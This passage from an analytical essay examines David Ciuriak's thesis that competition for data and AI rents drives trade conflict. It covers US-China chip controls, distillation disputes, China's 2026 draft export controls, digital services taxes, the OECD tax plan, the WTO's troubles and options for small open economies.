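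Lost jobs are also a plausible cause of the trade war. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that competition from China cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Anger over lost jobs can last for years before a candidate like Trump turns it into policy, which answers an objection Ciuriak and Ptashkina could raise, that the losses came years before the trade war.

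Security motives are harder to separate from the pursuit of rents, because a government that wants to protect profits can always say it is protecting the nation. Danilin notes in *The U.S.-China Tech War* that the official reason for the 2019 sanctions on Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE was that their equipment was insecure and could help Beijing spy. That may have been the real reason, but the official statement alone is not enough to show that it was.

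A better test is how the United States treats countries that compete for the same rents but are not military rivals. Japan challenged American companies in cars and chips in the 1980s. Ciuriak's *Economic Doctrine Is in Flux* (2021) lists export limits and trade talks with Japan among the strategic trade policies of that period. In 1987 Washington put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics and other goods in a dispute over chips, but it did not try to cut Japan off from advanced technology. Today the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC earn large profits in chipmaking, and Washington works with both to keep the most advanced chips from China.

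These cases suggest that competition for rents can cause a serious trade dispute between allies, but that a state tries to hold back another's whole technology sector only when the two are also military rivals. Two or three examples cannot prove this, and Japan was easier to pressure because it depended on American protection.

Ciuriak's later work gives power a larger role. In *The Geopolitics of the Data-Driven Economy* (2021), he argues that the new technologies erode the established advantages of the United States, and that states act both to gain a first-mover advantage and to avoid falling behind. In 2023, he named military advantage alongside rents as a reason AI matters to governments. This broader account fits the evidence better, but it makes rents one of several causes of conflict.

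### What happened after 2020

The 2020 paper forecast a new era of conflict with new tools and weapons. Since then, the United States and China have restricted the technology they sell to each other, which supports the forecast. Rents were the reason for some of these restrictions but not others.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Like a subsidy, such controls give American AI companies an advantage, but they do so by raising Chinese competitors' costs. They also cause American chip companies to lose sales. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier controls. When the United States began to require a licence to sell it to China in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion.

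A government that only wanted rents would have little reason to accept that loss, unless it expected to gain more from AI later. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said shortly before the 2022 chip controls that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes as hubris a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage over China and remain the dominant technological and geopolitical power. Security best explains the controls, though hopes of future rents probably helped win support for them.

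The US government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China is the clearest case of rent-seeking. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of the H20 chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including those bound for China.

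A payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military, so security cannot explain the cut. Officials argued that allowing the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that argument applies equally without the payment. The first deal was worth very little because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million.

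Rents and security both help to explain the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). If a company spends $1 billion on a model and a competitor can reproduce much of what the model does by training on its answers, the competitor can charge less and take part of the rent. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

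Washington is also worried about losing its lead. According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute resembles the older conflicts over intellectual property, but the asset is now a trained model, or what Ciuriak calls machine knowledge capital.

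China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 also have mixed motives. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, according to the state-run Global Times report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 involve AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Officials cited national security and the "misuse and abuse" of technology as reasons, Chan (2026) reported in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

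Security clearly explains some of the proposed bans, such as those on the core technology of AI agents for national defence and of models trained on sensitive national data. Other parts of the draft look more like attempts to protect a commercial lead. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the rules would cover overseas deployment of restricted models but exempt access through programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore sell a model's answers to foreigners while keeping the model at home. Solar technology has limited military value, but China dominates the industry. Many Chinese solar manufacturers lost money in 2024 and 2025, so the aim there may be to keep that dominance rather than to protect current rents.

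The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, with a final version to follow. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), the consultant Leonhard Xu says the registration requirement for exporters would take effect immediately, even for exports already under way. The proposal came soon after President Xi Jinping visited the United States, when the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. China Money Network also reports trade expert Wendy Cutler's warning that Washington may soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

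## The proposal to share the profits, and how the paper was received

In the 2020 paper's conclusion, reprinted in *The pace of innovation in the data-driven economy*, Ciuriak proposes that governments negotiate at the WTO over how to divide the rents from data.

Ciuriak starts from the view that trade rules suit competitive markets. In slides from November 2021, he explained that countries can comfortably leave trade disputes to the law when no rents are at stake. Suppose a trade ruling costs a country $1 billion in steel profits. If those profits were the normal return on capital, investors can eventually earn about as much in another industry, and the country loses little. If they were rent, investors can't replace them by moving to another industry. The government then has a much stronger reason to defy the ruling, and a powerful government can often do so without penalty.

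Ciuriak considers national security and values "not negotiable", and he warns that arguing in those terms could lead to "mutually ruinous conflict". Money, however, can be split in any proportion, so he wants governments to tone down the rhetoric about security and values and concentrate on negotiating how to share rents, at an existing institution.

In slides from December 2019, Ciuriak sketched possible new WTO rules. Data would flow freely between countries, with exceptions for sovereignty, national security, free trade agreements and "taxes/gains-sharing". France, for example, could let Google collect data from French users but tax part of what Google earned from it. The slides give no tax rate and no method for measuring the rents.

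### Would a bargain hold?

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. His account is not part of Ciuriak's paper, but it is useful for testing the proposal.

Suppose the United States and China are competing for rents of 100 a year. An all-out economic conflict would cost each side 10 and give the United States a 60 percent chance of winning everything. The United States can expect 50 from the conflict and China 30, so any agreement that gives China between 30 and 50, and the United States the rest, is at least as good for both. This range widens as the costs of conflict rise. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that those costs are considerably larger than the efficiency losses economists usually measure.

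Fearon gave three reasons why states might still fail to agree. They may hide information from each other, they may not trust each other's promises, or the thing they want may be impossible to divide.

Hidden information is a problem here because each government knows more than its rival about its own technology and how much economic pain it would accept, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Nobody knows how large the future rents will be, either. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a levy on AI rents held by foreigners, but the size of those rents is an assumption, which the paper calls "a bet on a future durable margin". Uncertainty about the size of the rents is easier to handle than hidden information, because governments can agree on a percentage without knowing the total.

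Trust is a bigger problem. Suppose the United States promises China 35 a year, and its lead then grows until it would win a conflict 95 percent of the time. China could then expect to lose 5 by fighting, so the United States could stop paying without much fear that China would fight. If China sees this coming, it may prefer to fight while its chances are still 40 percent. The United States would face the same problem if it expected China to pull ahead.

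This creates a difficulty for Ciuriak, because in a winner-take-most market a small lead does grow. The same conditions that lead states to fight over data rents in his theory also make it harder for them to trust a deal to share those rents. Evidence from Amazon and web search suggests that extra data has diminishing returns, which weakens his explanation of the conflict but makes his remedy more plausible.

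Ciuriak is right that money can be divided, but he overstates the contrast with security. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Fearon also doubted that many disputes were truly indivisible, since states can compensate each other in other ways.

Governments may not be able to separate rents from security. In June 2025 Ciuriak called data both the "new oil" and the "new plutonium", because the same data and AI have commercial and military uses. For example, a Chinese maker of internet-connected cars can use driving data to improve its cars and earn more, but American officials worry that the connection could be used for spying or sabotage. The United States has restricted such technology from China and Russia, and a share of the carmaker's profits would not remove that worry. Paying a rival could make matters worse if it spent the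 money on weapons.

Few of these objections apply when France or Canada wants a share of Google's profits. Rent sharing therefore looks most feasible in disputes between allies over consumer platforms, and least feasible in the conflict between the United States and China, which Ciuriak most wanted to calm. He was doubtful about it even between allies, because American interests abroad align with those of the technology companies.

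### Digital services taxes and the OECD plan

Governments have mostly tried to share the rents through taxes. Older tax rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. As Ciuriak pointed out in 2025, a company can collect data in one country, process it in another and make money from it in a third, without owing tax on that money in any of them.

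France introduced a 3 percent digital services tax in 2019, and several other countries adopted similar taxes. These are a crude way to tax rent because they apply to revenue, not profit. A company that keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit loses a tenth of that profit to a 3 percent tax, while one that keeps 5 percent loses more than half. Companies can also pass on the cost. Google responded to Britain's 2 percent tax by adding a 2 percent fee to advertisers' bills for ads shown there.

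The United States saw these taxes as discrimination against its companies. In April 2020 the Washington think tank R Street (2020) urged American negotiators to bar them through trade agreements. That July, the US government announced 25 percent tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, but it suspended them before they took effect.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offered an alternative that was closer to rent sharing. Under a plan that more than 130 countries backed in October 2021, multinationals with revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10 percent of revenue would pay some tax where their customers were. Those countries could tax a quarter of the profit above the 10 percent threshold. For example, a company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $30 billion would have $20 billion above the threshold, of which $5 billion would be taxable in its customers' countries.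 At a rate of 20 percent, they would collect $1 billion between them.

Ciuriak thought the plan was far too small. In his November 2021 slides, he compared the $125 billion it would reallocate with the $160 billion countries could collect by taxing the "value of data extracted", which he put at $800 billion without showing how he calculated it. His comparison understates the gap, because the OECD's $125 billion was profit, not tax. At his own rate of 20 percent, it would yield only $25 billion, less than a sixth of the $160 billion.

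The plan has never taken effect. Its treaty needed ratification by at least 30 countries home to at least 60 percent of the companies covered, which in practice gave the United States a veto. Governments missed a June 2024 deadline for signing it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. The other half of the deal, a 15 percent minimum corporate tax, took effect in many countries, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules.

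Canada shows how hard it is for a small open economy to act alone. Its 3 percent tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would rescind it. The parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada was selling the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, so losing even 1 percent of those sales would have cost exporters more than C$5 billion a year. Talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent.

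India dropped its 6 percent levy on online advertising in April 2025, but Britain kept its digital tax when it reached a trade deal with Washington that May. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them. That threat fits Ciuriak's claim that power overrides rules when rents are at stake.

### The WTO since 2020

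The institution that Ciuriak described as "already in place" was in trouble before CIGI published his paper. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. In *Geoeconomics in a Multipolar World* (Ciuriak, 2022), he treated the shutdown as one of two events marking the end of the old world order, but misdated it to January 2019.

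Since then, a country that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no members. The United States did this in January 2023, after WTO panels rejected its claim that national security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. A rent-sharing treaty with a security exception like the one in Ciuriak's slides could face the same problem. The European Union, China, Canada and others have set up a substitute appeals system, but the United States has not joined.

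Countries could still negotiate at the WTO without a working appeals court, but the talks on electronic commerce have gone poorly too. They began in 2019, and the United States at first pressed for free flows of data. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for such rules. About 80 countries, not including the United States, settled on a text in July 2024. The text does not guarantee free data flows and contains nothing about sharing rents. Adding the text to the WTO's rules requires the consent of all members, and India is among those that have objected.

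Ciuriak said in 2025 that Washington favoured free data flows while it had "the strong suit" and changed its position as China grew stronger. The Biden administration said instead that it wanted room to regulate large technology companies at home, and both explanations may be true.

By June 2025 Ciuriak had lost much of his confidence in the existing institutions. He wrote that "new institutions are needed" and compared the situation to the London Conference of 1933, which in his view failed because governments had no shared understanding of the problem. He now wanted to begin with unofficial talks to agree on a diagnosis, followed by interim arrangements for trade and money. He still considered the WTO important for small and medium-sized countries.

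### Advice to small open economies

If the large powers won't share the rents, smaller countries have to find other ways to get some of them, or at least protect themselves. Ciuriak was fairly optimistic in June 2019, when he wrote that Canada had "good prospects" in the data-driven economy. He recommended much more public investment, policies to keep data and intellectual property in Canada, and a separate approach to foreign investors seeking technology.

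His advice in May 2022 was more defensive. He told small countries to diversify their trade, protect their innovation systems and stay out of the great powers' economic attacks on each other, while still joining in collective defence. He also recommended a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, in which a country starts by cooperating, retaliates if the other side fails to cooperate, and then returns to cooperation. Canada's experience in 2025 shows the limits of this strategy, because retaliation deters only if it hurts the other side, and Canada depends on American customers far more than the United States depends on Canadian ones.

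In June 2025 Ciuriak argued that a coalition was the safest choice. Canada had followed the United States in putting 100 percent tariffs on Chinese electric cars. China retaliated against Canadian canola products, and the United States imposed tariffs on Canadian steel, aluminium and cars anyway. Ciuriak was also wary of playing the two powers against each other, because he thought it would invite attacks from both. Canada has since moved in that direction. In January 2026 it agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a tariff of 6.1 percent in return for lower Chinese tariffs on canola.

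His proposed coalition could begin with the European Union and the members of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries and Britain. He also wanted small economies to form a caucus within the WTO. But each member would be tempted to make its own deal with Washington, and Trump had threatened to double tariffs on countries that banded together.

In July 2025, Ciuriak argued that spending on data below some critical scale "may be worse than useless" for a small open economy. If a company needs to invest more than $1 billion before data pays off, $100 billion spread over 100 companies could be wasted, while the same sum in one company could earn a return. He saw a "silver lining" in how little Canada had invested.

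This is hard to turn into policy. Ciuriak does not know where the threshold lies, and his evidence for it, weak productivity growth in Canada and Europe, is indirect. He also says that countries are "almost certainly underinvesting" in data-driven innovation. The two positions are compatible if governments concentrate their money on a few companies, but then they have to pick the right ones. He proposes measuring success by whether Canada produces superstar firms and "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. In January 2025 Canada had 21 unicorns, 3 percent of the American total, although its economy is usually estimated at about a tenth the size of the American economy.

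He saw a better opportunity in generative AI, which he thought could support hundreds of thousands of new firms building industrial applications. Developing such firms may be a more realistic way for smaller countries to earn rents than building another Google.

### Reception

The 2020 paper seems to have had little influence. Web searches turn up no sustained critique and no scholarly work that cites it, though a citation index might list some. Scholars of trade law cite Ciuriak's work from 2018, including his essay on the economics of data. By July 2026, SSRN had recorded 343 downloads of Ciuriak's working version and 2,689 views of its abstract. Those figures exclude people who read the paper on CIGI's website.

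The most substantial response is the August 2020 blog post *Data driven economies, conflicts and international trade regulation*. Its author calls the paper "brilliant" and praises its history, but considers a WTO deal on digital taxes only "an aspiration" given the state of negotiations. He or she also notes that the OECD was already working on the subject, and suggests that countries with little data industry would want something in return for joining a grand bargain, perhaps cuts to industrial and farm subsidies. But if the bargain shared rents, those countries would already gain from it. The United States would give up money, so it would be more likely to demand compensation.

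Ciuriak also wonders whether smaller trade agreements could offer a model, but notes that they did not cover digital services taxes. These agreements are still an important source of rules on data, and IISD (2026), a Canadian think tank, covers them alongside WTO law in its overview of the field.

Ciuriak has kept developing the argument. In a March 2022 paper, he again described a contest over technology in which power plays pushed the trading system aside. He repeated the sequence of land, machinery, intellectual property and data in papers of June and July 2025, but did not cite the 2020 paper in either.
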